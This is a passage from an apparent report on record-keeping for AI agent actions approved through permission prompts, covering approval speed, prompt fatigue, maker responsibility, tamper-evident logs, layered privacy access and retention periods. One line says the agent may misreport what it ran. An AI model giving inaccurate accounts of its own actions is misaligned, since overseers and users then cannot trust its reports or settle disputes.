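| The user's instructions | 9:05: "Send the auditor summary totals only" | Whether the action went against them |
| Who answered | The user, in person, on their own laptop | Whether they had the authority to approve it |
| How quickly | 0.9 seconds after the prompt appeared | Whether they could have read it |
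| How many earlier prompts | 99 since 9:00, of which they approved 98 | Whether the software had worn them down |

The user approved the weak prompt in 0.9 seconds. Its 22 words take about five and a half seconds to read, so the user plainly didn't read it. That would look careless on its own, but the maker looks at least as careless because of the 99 prompts that came before it. The first two rows matter most, because the prompt never mentioned the raw rows, and someone who had read every word could have made the same mistake. Most of the responsibility therefore belongs to the maker.

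When a standing rule or an automated reviewer approved the action, the record should show who set it up and what that person saw at the time. It should also include the versions of the agent and of the software that displayed the prompt, because either may have changed by the time anyone complains.

The record of what ran should come from the software that carried out the action, since the agent may misreport it. A separate confirmation from the outside service, such as a hotel's booking reference, helps show whether the action took effect. If the user later withdrew the approval or complained, the record should also include the time they did so.

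The maker usually holds the log and is also a party to the dispute. Users should therefore be able to download their own copy, and the software should store entries so that later changes can be detected. If the maker can't produce a record it should have kept, the doubt should count against the maker, as it does against a bank under Regulation E.

A record this detailed also tracks someone's working day. Jenkins and colleagues describe a paradox in which the logs that make a system accountable become surveillance, and suggest layered records with different levels of access. A manager might see that the agent emailed the auditor, while only someone investigating a complaint could open the attachment or see how fast an employee answered the prompt. Nobody should use response times to rank staff.

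Deleting old records limits the harm from a leak, but deleting them too early destroys evidence. The AI Act requires organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, while victims of payment fraud in the UK have 13 months to claim. For payments and disclosures of sensitive data, the longer period is safer. Organisations can delete the record of a calendar entry much sooner if nobody has questioned it.
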